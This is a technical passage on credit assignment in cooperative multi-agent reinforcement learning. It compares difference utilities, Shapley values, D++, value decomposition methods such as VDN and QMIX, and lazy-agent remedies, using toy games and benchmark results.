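1. For each quantity in the first part, it predicts how much the agent's action will change it.
2. It subtracts the average change over all actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its current policy.
3. It multiplies the result by a weight, which is high if the quantity strongly affects the opponents' next response or the team's predicted value.
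4. It adds up these products and pays the agent a fraction of the sum on top of the team reward.

The second step has the form of AU, but the result isn't a difference utility, because LEICA adds it to the team reward as a new goal. The calculation uses the size of each change and of its effect on the team's value, but not their signs, so an agent can earn the extra reward with an influential mistake. Only the team reward discourages this. LEICA gives agents a signal about which actions have consequences, but it loses the guarantee of factoredness.

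The main tests used SMAX, a faster version of the StarCraft battles. Kim, Byeon and colleagues created 63 opponent strategies, combined them with three starting distances, trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of the combinations, and tested the teams on both those combinations and new ones. The table shows the average percentage of battles won in five scenarios, with eight runs for each scenario and training set.

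| Method | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 61.0 | 34.5 |
| MAPPO with a network that infers the opponents' strategy | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| LEICA | 78.2 | 59.5 |

In further tests with ten training combinations, removing the counterfactual step from the extra reward hurt performance more than removing the reward altogether. A version of LEICA with a hand-made division of the state won 76.0% of the time against familiar opponents and 56.5% against new ones. Without the extra reward, these figures fell to 59.4% and 28.1%. When the extra reward remained but the program no longer subtracted the average change, they fell to 29.2% and 17.0%, below plain MAPPO's 53.7% and 19.7%. Without the subtraction, agents probably sought out situations in which any action causes large changes, even if their own choice made no difference.

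LEICA also depends on dividing the state correctly. When the researchers moved a random 10% of the quantities to the wrong part, the win rate against new opponents fell from 56.5% to 39.1%. When they moved 50%, it fell to 22.7%, close to MAPPO's. Because LEICA measures influence one step at a time, it can also miss effects that appear only after several steps with no visible change in between. In the door example, it could credit the agent if the open door soon changed how the opponents moved, but might not if they reacted only much later.

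## Redundant agents and tasks that need several agents at once

COMA and similar methods compare values of G when one agent's action changes and the other agents' actions stay fixed. Even when those values are exact, the comparison can be a poor measure of what an agent contributes. If two agents are doing a job that one could do, removing either of them doesn't lower G. G also doesn't rise when one agent starts a job that needs two and the other hasn't started.

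### One repair, two agents

Suppose each of two agents can either repair a broken machine or stay idle. G increases by 1 if at least one agent repairs it and decreases by 0.3 for each agent that does. The table shows G and each repairer's difference utility, which here is WLU with the clamp at "absent". An idle agent always receives 0.

| Number of repairers | G | Difference utility of each repairer |
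|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

If one agent is already repairing the machine, the other receives −0.3 for joining and 0 for staying idle. It learns to stay idle, which is right, because joining would lower G from 0.7 to 0.4.

The numbers in the last row are an odd measure of what each agent achieved. The two repairers receive a total of −0.6, although together they raised G from 0 to 0.4. The −0.3 is still the right incentive for each agent individually, but if both withdraw at once, G falls to 0. Each would then receive 0.7 for repairing alone, so both may come back. Random exploration usually leads them to act differently eventually.

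If repairers cost nothing, G is 1 with either one or two repairers, so when there are two, each receives 0. The same can happen to rovers in one of the layouts Yliniemi and colleagues use, where a single valuable site lies on one side of the map and several lesser ones on the other. A second observation of a site adds nothing, so two rovers equally close to the valuable site both receive 0 for observing it. Either can gain by leaving for an unobserved lesser site, which raises the other's reward to the full value of the valuable site.

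### Shapley values

A designer who wants to divide the credit fairly can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The agents join the team one at a time, and each receives the amount by which G changes when it joins. Since this depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For n agents,

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_orders [v(agents before i, and i) − v(agents before i)],

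where v(S) is the value of G if the agents in S make their actual moves and all others are absent.

With two repairers, the first to join adds 0.7 and the second adds −0.3. Each agent comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives the average, (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2. These shares add up to G, agents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and an agent that never changes G receives nothing.

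The shares are fair but not factored. When one agent is working, a second receives 0 for staying idle and 0.2 for joining, so it joins and G falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A third also joins, because three repairers still receive 0.033 each, even though G falls to 0.1. A fourth would lose by joining, so the team settles on three repairers. The agents keep joining much as the herders kept adding cows.

The Shapley value fails here because its average includes teams that don't exist. When one agent is already repairing, only the order in which the newcomer joins last matches the newcomer's actual choice, and its contribution in that order is −0.3. The other order credits the newcomer with 0.7 for a repair that its partner is already doing.

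No other fair division would solve this, if "fair" means that the shares always add up to G, the two agents are treated alike and an idle agent gets nothing. For such a rule to be factored, the second repairer must receive less than the 0 it would get for staying idle. By symmetry, so must the first, but two negative shares cannot add up to 0.4. Giving each agent half of G, which is the team reward divided by two, avoids the contradiction only because it gives an idle agent as much as the one that did the repair.

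### What Shapley values cost to compute

Ten agents can join in 3,628,800 orders. Many orders share the same coalitions (the groups of agents already present), so the designer needs only one value of G for each coalition, but that is still 2^10 = 1,024 values for ten agents and about a million for 20. WLU for ten agents requires only eleven values.

In deep reinforcement learning, a network has to estimate these values, including those of coalitions that never acted on their own. The usual way to reduce the computation is to sample. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a sampled approximation loses some of the Shapley value's attractive properties, such as symmetry. In the repair game, for example, a single sampled order would give one repairer 0.7 and the other −0.3, although they did the same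 thing.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes SQDDPG, a Shapley-based method, in a comparison on simulated robot tasks. SQDDPG did fairly well when two robots had to pass through a doorway, but less well in tasks with three and four robots. Wang and colleagues suspect that the errors in its Shapley estimates grow with team size. That is plausible, but the larger teams also had different tasks, herding sheep and collecting balls, so the comparison doesn't isolate team size.

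### When nobody gains by starting alone

In a variant of this example, the machine is so heavy that only two agents together can repair it. The repair still adds 1 to G, and each agent that tries still subtracts 0.3. G is therefore 0 if nobody tries, −0.3 if one agent tries alone and 0.4 if both do.

An agent that tries to repair the machine has a difference utility of −0.3 if it is alone and 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7 if its partner also tries. Both signals are correct, and both "nobody tries" and "both try" are equilibria. Which one the agents reach depends on how often they try at the same time. If the partner tries with probability q, trying is worth 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 on average. Agents that choose at random between two actions have q = 0.5 and learn to repair the machine, while those that choose among seven have q = 1/7 and learn to leave it alone.

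In a tightly coupled task, an agent's action has value only if enough others take matching actions at the same time, so an agent acting alone gets no learning signal, even if there is no penalty for trying. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) gives the example of a task that needs three agents. If only one of them is doing the right thing, the task remains undone with or without that agent, so its difference utility is zero. If each rover is at a certain site a tenth of the time, independently of the others, three rovers are all there together once in a thousand steps on average, and six rovers once in a million.

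### Adding partners instead of removing the agent

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, turned the counterfactual round. Instead of asking what G would be without the agent, they ask what it would be with several copies of it:

D++_i(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n.

For a site worth V that counts only if three rovers observe it, a lone rover receives nothing with one copy and V/2 with two. If a second rover is already there, one copy is enough and each rover's reward rises to V. Dividing by n thus tells a rover how close the task is to completion. (Setting n to −1 turns the formula into the ordinary difference utility.)

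Once three real rovers are there, further copies add nothing and D++ on its own gives no signal. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, set out the full procedure, which combines both rewards:

1. Compute the agent's ordinary difference utility.
2. Compute D++ with as many copies as the task could require.
3. If the difference utility is at least as high, pay that.
4. Otherwise add copies one at a time, and pay D++ as soon as it rises.

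An agent that starts repairing the heavy machine alone has a difference utility of −0.3. With one copy of the agent added, G would be 0.4, so the agent receives D++ = 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. If its partner joins, a third repairer would only lower G, so the agent receives its difference utility, which is also 0.7. An idle agent's copies would also be idle, so it receives 0. Starting the repair is therefore always better than staying idle, and both agents learn to do it.

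But the D++ reward is no longer factored. When the first agent starts alone, its private utility rises from 0 to 0.7 while G falls from 0 to −0.3. By Theorem 1, an agent's move can affect a factored utility only through G, but in D++ the move also determines what the copies do. If the partner has broken down and never comes, the agent will keep trying, which lowers G by 0.3 without completing the task.

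The same can happen to rovers. Suppose a site worth 10 needs six rovers and another, worth 1, needs one. A lone rover receives 10/5 = 2 at the big site and 1 at the small one, so it leaves the small site for the big one, and G falls from 1 to 0 unless five others follow. The method gives up factoredness for a chance of finding better joint moves, and whether this helps depends on how likely the missing partners are to arrive.

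Zerbel and Tumer address this with a supervisor that suggests which copies to add. In their task, rovers must watch every side of a polygon at once. When a rover is alone at a hexagon, the supervisor can suggest copies that do nothing, which makes the D++ reward zero. At a triangle, which needs only two more rovers, it suggests useful copies. They report that teams settled on the desired behaviour more reliably with suggestions, but the method requires knowing which joint actions are worth encouraging.

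### Rover teams with D++

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 rovers and 10 sites, where each site needed three observers in one experiment and six in another. Each rover had neural network controllers, which were improved by mutating them, testing them in random teams and keeping the best. In further tests, nine rovers of different types had to observe 15 sites, each of which needed one rover of each of three types, or three of one type and one of each of the others. D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference utility, which had particular trouble with mixed teams and tighter coupling.

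The result for mixed teams is hard to reconcile with later work. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that D++ works when all rovers are alike but fails with three types. The formula gives reason to expect this, since copies of a rover cannot replace a rover of another type. Drawing the types of the hypothetical partners at random worked better. Learning from experience which types tended to complete a task, and drawing those more often, improved on random drawing by more than 40%. The learned choice kept its advantage with up to 15 types, while D++ with plain copies scored almost nothing with more than nine. The learning method requires each rover to know which types exist, and rovers that started with a strong false belief about which types were useful failed to correct it.

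D++ also requires a formula for G and must evaluate it several times for every agent at every step. A learned reward model could replace the formula, but it needs examples of successful joint actions, which are very rare in tightly coupled tasks. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty. They add a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated value of G with the copies present. This gives untried joint actions higher values, which drop if the actions turn out badly. When sites needed three observers, this method did significantly better than a neural network model and about as well as D++ with the exact formula. It continued to outperform the neural network when sites needed up to nine observers.

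Other remedies do not use counterfactual partners. *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer) changes the number of agents a task needs step by step during training. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) rewards agents for exploring. Its program compares an agent's latest observation with its previous one to see which is more typical of what that agent has observed so far in the episode. The published description says the reward is higher for observations that fit the team's behaviour, but the algorithm reverses the sign, which favours unusual observations. Agents trained this way scored substantially higher than agents that explored only for themselves. Like LEICA's extra reward, this one is not guaranteed to be factored.

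### Counterfactuals for groups

Zhao and Xie describe a warehouse where agents A, B and C carry a fridge together while D does nothing. A may also carry a backpack alone. Part of the reward then depends on one agent and part on three, so Zhao and Xie compute counterfactuals for groups of different sizes. Their method, MACA, extends COMA's baseline by averaging over the possible actions of every agent in a group instead of just one agent's. The result is the same as COMA's baseline for a group of one and MAPPO's for the whole team.

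In the original repair game, one agent suffices. If both agents repair with probability 0.5, comparing the two baselines from agent 1's point of view shows what changes.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | Advantage, averaging over agent 1 | Advantage, averaging over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Repairs | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Repairs | Idle | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Idle | Repairs | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
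| Idle | Idle | 0 | −0.35 | −0.45 |

With either baseline, repairing has an average advantage of 0.1 and staying idle −0.1, so the expected update is the same. This holds for any group that includes the agent. A badly chosen group can therefore add noise, but it cannot bias the expected update as a wrong effect set can. Group baselines also don't directly help when no agent has an incentive to start work on the heavy machine.

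MACA uses a weighted mixture of three baselines: one for the agent alone, one for the whole team, and one for a group of agents whose behaviour seems related to the agent's own. An attention network finds this group by learning how strongly to weigh each agent's observation when processing another's. A separate search procedure adjusts the mixture's weights to maximise the team's results.

Zhao and Xie tested MACA on SMAC and on its successor SMACv2, whose battles are more random. They ran all methods in the same training program, five times each per battle. In the easier SMAC battles, MAPPO often won over 90% of the time, so MACA had little room to do better. Across the six SMACv2 battles, MACA won an average of 72%, MAPPO 47% and COMA 3%. The next table shows the win percentages in two battles when Zhao and Xie removed some of the baselines.

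| Baselines used | 5 marines against 6 | 10 Protoss units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| Agent alone and whole team | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Related group and whole team | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Agent alone and related group | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Whole team only | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| Related group only | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Agent alone only | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The version with only the whole-team baseline, which is MAPPO with an attention network, did little better than plain MAPPO (75.2% and 53.0%), so most of the gain comes from the mixture.

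The last row is harder to explain. With exact values, averaging over the agent alone should be the least noisy choice, and in the repair game it is. Errors in the critic seem a more likely cause than the suggestion Zhao and Xie cite, that COMA settles on safe but inferior actions, as in the climbing game, because MAPPO has the same expected update and doesn't collapse.

MACA's critic cannot represent a repair whose value depends on whether another agent is already doing it. To avoid evaluating every combination of actions, the critic takes the agents' action probabilities as input and passes them through a linear layer. This makes the mean-field shortcut exact, but it also means the critic can only add up the agents' separate effects. Agents trained with a more flexible critic nevertheless won slightly less often in the first battle (84.0%) and clearly less often in the second (64.7%). These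 battles may depend less on interactions between the agents' actions than the warehouse example suggests, or the flexible critic may have been harder to train.

### Ranking the agents

Wang and colleagues replace the counterfactual with a simpler comparison of which of two agents is contributing more. Their method, MARS-RA, makes this comparison with a large multimodal model, which can interpret both images and text. The model receives the task description and the camera images of two robots, and outputs either the robot that is contributing more or a tie. It judges each pair of images once in each order, because such models can favour whichever image comes first.

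A standard statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the answers into a score c_i for each agent. It assumes that the judge prefers agent i to agent j with probability

exp(c_i) / [exp(c_i) + exp(c_j)]

and chooses the scores that fit the answers best. If the judge prefers one of two robots in three out of four comparisons, their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The program then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, in this case to 0.75 and 0.25.

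Using these scores directly as rewards would repeat the problem with Shapley values. In the repair game, a judge would presumably call two repairers equal and give each 0.5, so the second agent would gain by joining. MARS-RA instead gives each agent the team reward plus an extra reward based on how its score changes from one step to the next. This extra reward is proportional to γψ_(t+1) − ψ_t, where ψ_t is the rescaled score at step t and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, and since the program sets the final score to zero, only −ψ_0 remains. The agent's actions cannot affect its starting score, so its total reward is the team's return minus a term outside its control, which is a difference utility for the whole episode. Wrong rankings can slow learning, but they don't change the agent's objective.

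Wang and colleagues tested this on three tasks with simulated robots that drop out when their batteries run down and return later. They trained each method five times, for 50 million steps each time. Robots trained with this method succeeded in 52% of attempts at passing a doorway (two robots), 68% at herding sheep (three) and 46% at collecting balls (four). Every method from earlier work stayed below 50% on all three tasks, and COMA learned no meaningful cooperation. Asking the same model to score each robot, instead of asking it for comparisons, led to unstable learning and worse results overall. Two real robots, trained in a simulated copy of the building, succeeded at the doorway task in 16 of 25 runs.

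As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with the benchmark's detailed reward function in only a little over 70% of comparisons, and most errors occurred when all the robots were facing a wall. Using more accurate models and repeating questions both improved the robots' success, but repetition removes only random errors. Wang and colleagues prove that the scores converge to the model's underlying preferences, which match the Shapley values only if the model already judges by them.

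The number of comparisons grows with the square of the team's size, far more slowly than the number of coalitions. Ten agents require 90 comparisons at each step, counting each pair in both orders, compared with 1,024 coalition values. But each comparison is a call to a large model, so judging two robots at each of 50 million steps would take 100 million calls.

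## Lazy agents and value decomposition

An agent in a jointly rewarded team sometimes learns to contribute little while the others do the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the lazy agent problem. Their example is a football team of two players who share one reward, the number of goals the team scores. With some invented numbers, the weaker player becomes lazy as follows:

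1. Early in training, one player happens to become the better scorer. It scores with 40% of its shots, the other with 10%.
2. The weaker player tries both shooting and passing. A shot brings the team 0.1 goals on average, and a pass to the better player brings 0.4.
3. The weaker player learns to pass, and from then on it shoots only when it explores.
4. Shooting improves with practice. The better player now takes nearly all the shots and improves further, while the weaker one stays near 10%.
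5. The gap widens, which gives the weaker player even more reason to pass.

If the weaker player needed 1,000 shots to catch up, the team might score up to 300 fewer goals in the meantime. A learner that compares its actions at its current skill level has no reason to accept that loss.

### Why a well-aligned agent stops working

The team reward is perfectly factored, so misaligned goals can't explain the laziness. At its current skill level, the weaker player lowers the world utility when it shoots. Sunehag and colleagues also observed laziness when a single central learner controlled both agents, where there is only one goal. The learner found a useful policy for one agent, and whenever the other explored, it interfered with the first and the reward fell.

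The footballer has an exploration problem. A difference utility wouldn't solve it, because a shot would still give the player 0.3 less reward than a pass. The reward would be less noisy, so the player would just learn this sooner.

Agents that learn separately can also become lazy because they receive rewards they did nothing to earn. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that lazy agents may fail to understand whether they caused the reward. When the team reward is noisy, an agent may need hundreds of episodes to detect what its own work adds, and until then idling seems about as good as working. This is a failure of learnability, and in this case a less noisy reward does help.

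### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition networks, or VDN. Each agent has its own network, which takes the agent's history of observations h_i and gives a value Q_i for each action. The value of a joint action is the sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).

No agent has a reward of its own. Training compares the sum with the team's reward r plus the discounted value of the best next actions, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error

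[r + γ · Σ_i max Q_i(next step) − Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)]².

Suppose two agents take actions with values of 2 and 1, and the episode ends with a reward of 5. The values sum to 3, which is 2 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 both values rise by 0.2, even if only one agent earned the reward. Training separates the agents' credit over many episodes. If one agent is about to deliver an object, only that agent's observations predict the reward, so the error shrinks most when its network accounts for the reward.

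Afterwards each agent picks the action with its own highest value. This also maximises the sum, so ten agents with five actions each compare only 50 values instead of the values of almost ten million joint actions. The individual values have no meaning by themselves, because adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves the sum unchanged. This is why Amato says that each Q_i is strictly a utility and not an estimate of any particular return.

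### The maze experiments

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent saw only a window of five by five squares around and ahead of it. There were three games:

- **Fetch.** The agents collect objects on one side of the map and bring them back to the other. The team gets 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery.
- **Switch.** The agents start at opposite ends and must swap sides, and they may have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The team gets a point whenever one reaches its goal.
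- **Checkers.** One agent earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses it 10 for a lemon. For the other agent, the figures are 1 and 1. A wall of lemons stands between the agents and the apples.

The experiments covered seven tasks, including three maps each of Fetch and Switch. Each of nine architectures trained ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes per run. All the architectures that gave each agent its own additive value performed much better than separate learners with the team reward or a central learner that chose joint actions. In Fetch, the learned values also divided credit sensibly. An agent's value rose sharply just before it delivered an object, although the whole team received the reward.

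Decomposition alone did not eliminate lazy agents. On the Fetch map with one corridor, one agent was still lazy when the two had separate networks, possibly because an exploring agent easily blocks the corridor. The problem disappeared when both agents used the same network weights and received a label for their role. With shared weights, whatever one agent learns about fetching is immediately available to the other, so neither falls behind for lack of practice. But shared weights caused problems in Checkers, since the two agents' rewards differed by a factor of ten.

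These experiments had only two agents, so they don't show how well the method scales. Later results also raise doubts about whether decomposition is necessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites two studies in which IPPO with shared weights, trained on the team reward alone, matched value decomposition and counterfactual baselines on StarCraft benchmarks. It also cites a hide-and-seek game in which agents with shared weights and a team reward developed a division of labour.

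### QMIX and agreement at the best action

A sum is a restrictive way to combine values. *QMIX* (2018) starts from the observation that agents can choose their actions separately even without one. It is enough that the team value never falls when an agent's own value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

A separate mixing network combines the agents' values into the team value Q_tot. Its weights can't be negative, so Q_tot never falls when an agent's value rises. Other networks compute these weights from the full state of the game, so the influence of each agent's value can change with the situation. The mixing network can approximate any monotonic function, including those that a sum can't represent, such as the smaller of two values. Agents need the mixing network only during training.

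*QMIX* notes that monotonicity is sufficient for separate choices but not necessary. *QTRAN* (2019) states the exact requirement, the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the result must be the joint action with the highest team value:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n)).

IGM resembles factoredness but requires the agents' own values to agree with the team payoff only at the best joint action. In the climbing game, suppose each agent values its first action at 1 and its other two at 0. IGM holds, because the two first actions together yield the maximum payoff, 11. But factoredness fails, because when B plays its second action, A raises its own value by switching from its second action to its first, while the team payoff drops from 7 to −30.

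In return, agents whose values satisfy IGM for the true payoffs go straight to the payoff of 11, whereas agents with perfectly factored rewards may settle for 7.

VDN and QMIX satisfy a stronger condition than IGM. In both, the team value preserves each agent's ranking of its own actions when the other agents' actions are fixed. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points this out for QMIX. This condition is close to the sign condition for factoredness, though QMIX also allows the team value to stay the same when an agent's value rises.

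But the team value here is a learned estimate, and factoredness concerns the true world utility, G. In a single round, each Q_i depends only on the agent's own action. Like any such utility, it can agree with G everywhere only if G ranks that agent's actions the same way whatever the other agents do. Otherwise the estimated team value must be wrong somewhere, and the agents may choose a worse joint action as a result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) objects to using QMIX for language models on similar grounds, because the effect of a message depends heavily on its context.

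### Fitting the repair game

The repair game violates this requirement because repairing raises G by 0.7 if the other agent is idle but lowers it by 0.3 if the other agent is already repairing. The table shows the best additive approximation and the best monotonic approximation when all four outcomes are weighted equally.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | Additive fit | Monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
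| Repairs | Repairs | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Repairs | Idle | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Idle | Repairs | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Idle | Idle | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

G averages 0.55 over the two outcomes in which an agent repairs and 0.35 over the two in which it is idle. The additive fit subtracts half the overall average from each, which gives the agent a value of 0.325 for repairing and 0.125 for idling. Both agents therefore repair, and G is 0.4, although 0.7 was possible.

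The monotonic fit has a total squared error of 0.06 instead of 0.25, but it also leads both agents to repair. It can rate a single repair by either agent above no repair only if each agent's own value is higher for repairing.

The additive fit gives the right answer for the heavy machine, which takes two agents to repair. G averages 0.05 when an agent tries and −0.15 when it stays idle, so both agents try and G reaches its maximum of 0.4. The difference is again 0.2, so it doesn't show whether a job needs both agents or only one.

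Adding a third agent to the original game reverses the error. If every agent picks at random, any given agent's two teammates are both idle a quarter of the time, so its repair adds 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 on average. An additive model fitted to these data makes all three agents idle, which leaves the machine broken.

### The credit assignment hidden in the sum

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what an additive model learns in general. They assume that the agents chose their actions independently when the data were collected, and that every joint action had some chance of occurring. For n agents in a single round, the best fit is

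Q_i(a) = E[G | agent i plays a] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[G] + w_i,

where both averages are over the data and the constants w_i add up to zero. The first term is the average result of an action, and the second is a baseline. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore call this an implicit counterfactual credit assignment and compare it to difference rewards and COMA. Nobody designed it into VDN. It follows from fitting a sum to a shared reward.

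The factor (n − 1)/n makes the agents' values add up to the team value. If every joint action yields 1, each of four agents gets a value of ¼, while COMA's advantage would be 0 for each. An advantage of 0 is fine for COMA, which uses advantages only to adjust action probabilities, but Q-learning needs the correct total to estimate the value of earlier steps.

In the earlier split of G into four parts, an agent's additive value in VDN contains only the average effect of its own move and a constant. The aristocrat utility also keeps the interaction between the agent's move and the others' moves. VDN drops this interaction, which removes all the noise from the other agents. When G is the product of the agents' signs and each sign is equally likely, both remaining terms are zero, so every action has the same value.

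### Why the data matter

The additive fit weights each joint action by how often it occurs, so it changes with the agents' behaviour. Suppose agent 1 repairs in 95% of rounds and agent 2 in 5%. Agent 1's value is then 0.65 higher for repairing, and agent 2's is 0.25 higher for staying idle. The agents' highest-valued actions now form the best joint action, which they did not when the model was fitted to data from random behaviour.

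Wang, Ren and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data come from the current policy with sufficiently little exploration, at least one stable set of additive values leads to the optimal policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents will find that set. If both agents repair in 95% of rounds, each finds that idling is better by 0.25. If both switch to idling, each finds that repairing is better by 0.65, and they may switch back together. Two agents with identical networks and inputs can't escape this cycle, because they always have the same preferences. The role labels that Sunehag and colleagues added can make their preferences differ.

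In longer tasks with old or random data, the errors can also build up. Wang, Ren and colleagues constructed a task with two agents, two states and two actions in which the additive values grow without limit if the data are uniformly random and the discount factor is above 0.8. VDN's values diverged on this task, but training was stable when the data came from the current policy with an exploration rate of 0.1 or 0.01.

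*Weighted QMIX* (2020) instead changes the fit by giving errors on some joint actions more weight than others. Amato reports that some choice of weights always makes the agents' separate choices optimal. In the repair game, for instance, the designer could count errors for "agent 1 idle, agent 2 repairs" only a twentieth as much as the rest. The best monotonic fit then has agent 1 repair and agent 2 stay idle. But the right weights depend on the solution the agents are looking for, so the method has to estimate them during training.

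QTRAN trains an unrestricted team value alongside a sum of agent values. After a shift by a constant, the sum must equal the team value at the agents' preferred joint action and may exceed it elsewhere. Suppose agent 2's repair costs 0.4 instead of 0.3, so that the best outcome is for agent 1 to repair alone. The requirement is met if agent 1's values are 0.7 for repairing and 0.65 for idling, and agent 2's are −0.05 and 0. These values overstate G when both agents repair or neither does, but they lead to the right choice. A plain additive fit to all four outcomes would still have both agents repair.

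QPLEX, a later method, can represent any team value that satisfies IGM. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that learning with the full class of such values converges to the optimum, provided each agent observes the full state. On nine StarCraft maps, they trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on fixed data recorded during an earlier VDN run, and gave every agent the full state, as the proof requires. QTRAN and QPLEX did well, while VDN did poorly.

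### Redundant engineering systems

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) tested whether redundancy causes the same trouble in a larger task. The system has four components that wear out, each with its own agent. At every step, an agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, so a lower k means more redundancy, and k = 4 means none.

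With only four components, a conventional planning program can find a nearly optimal central plan. Most tests of multi-agent learning lack such a plan. The table shows the expected cost of the best of ten training runs for each method, so lower is better. The last column shows a maintenance rule with the best inspection interval and repair threshold that Bhustali and colleagues could find.

| Components that must work | Central plan | VDN | QMIX | Maintenance rule |
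|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 746.6 | 747.5 | 913.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 309.3 | 309.2 | 358.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 148.9 | 144.3 | 159.3 |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 70.2 |

Without redundancy, both methods match the central plan (VDN's slight lead is within sampling error). When one component is enough, VDN costs 15% more than the central plan and QMIX 12% more. Both still beat the maintenance rule in every system.

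Bhustali and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-agent game that has the same structure as the repair game. Under an additive fit to all outcomes, an agent's value for repairing exceeds its value for doing nothing by half the failure penalty minus the repair cost. This holds whether the system needs one component or both, so the agents repair both whenever the penalty is more than twice the repair cost. Bhustali and colleagues also prove that a monotonic model such as QMIX can't reproduce the full ranking of outcomes in the redundant game. This doesn't support their conclusion that QMIX can't represent the best joint action, because a monotonic model can still rank a single repair first, as the weighted fit above does.

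The additive fit probably isn't the whole explanation either. The average extra cost across all the methods with separate agents rose from 0.3% without redundancy to 10.3% with the most redundancy, and several of these methods don't decompose values at all. One that adjusts each agent's policy using a central critic cost 6.3% more than the plan, with the same amount of training data as VDN. Value decomposition therefore did worse than some alternatives under redundancy, but all these methods cost more than the plan. Bhustali and colleagues traced the extra costs to different causes in different policies, including too many repairs and badly timed inspections.

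VDN also did poorly in the climbing game. Its best runs settled on a joint action with a payoff of 6, which one agent could have raised to 7 by changing its own action. The learned value of that joint action was accurate (5.99), but the optimal joint action was valued at −8.95 instead of 11. QMIX reached 11 in only a few runs.

### Rewarding agents for having an effect

Laziness is especially likely when rewards are rare, for example when a team learns only at the end whether it won. In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) therefore give agents an extra reward for influencing the world around them. The paper divides the state into an internal part, which belongs to the agents, and an external part, such as the enemy units or the ball. An agent is "fully lazy" if its action has no causal effect on the external part.

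Their method, LAIES, estimates this effect in three steps:

1. A network learns to predict the next external state from the current situation and the joint action.
2. The program replaces the agent's action with each of its other available actions and averages the predictions.
3. It measures how far this average is from the prediction for the agent's real action. A larger distance earns a larger reward.

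A second extra reward does the same for the whole team's joint action. Liu and colleagues report the best results to date on sparse-reward versions of the StarCraft battles and a football simulator.

The repair game shows why the team's reward is needed. Suppose one agent's repair has no effect when the other agent is also repairing. If both repair, changing either agent's action alone leaves the machine repaired, so by this definition both are fully lazy. Their effect appears only in the comparison for the joint action, where both actions change together.

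Like LEICA's extra reward, this one is not a difference utility, and an agent can earn it by making an influential mistake, such as kicking the ball towards its own goal. Liu and colleagues concede that laziness may involve more than a lack of influence on the external state.

Pina and colleagues instead penalise an agent when they find no causal relation between its observations and the team's reward. They also tested a method that learns to detect these relations automatically. In their experiments, the penalty led independent learners to behave more intelligently. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) applies the idea without central training and also reports better team performance. The penalty addresses rewards that an agent did nothing to earn, but it may also affect an agent that rightly stays out of the way.

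### When an agent should be idle

In the best week of the bar problem, the 132 agents on the crowded night contribute almost nothing to G, but any of them would lower it by moving to a good night. A reward for having an effect, or a penalty for having none, could push them to move.

A less obvious case occurs in Checkers, where the less sensitive agent should leave the apples to its partner, who earns ten times as much for them, and clear the lemons out of the way, losing 1 point for each. Judged by its own points alone, this agent only hurts the team, but its partner would lose 10 points for every lemon it had to eat itself.

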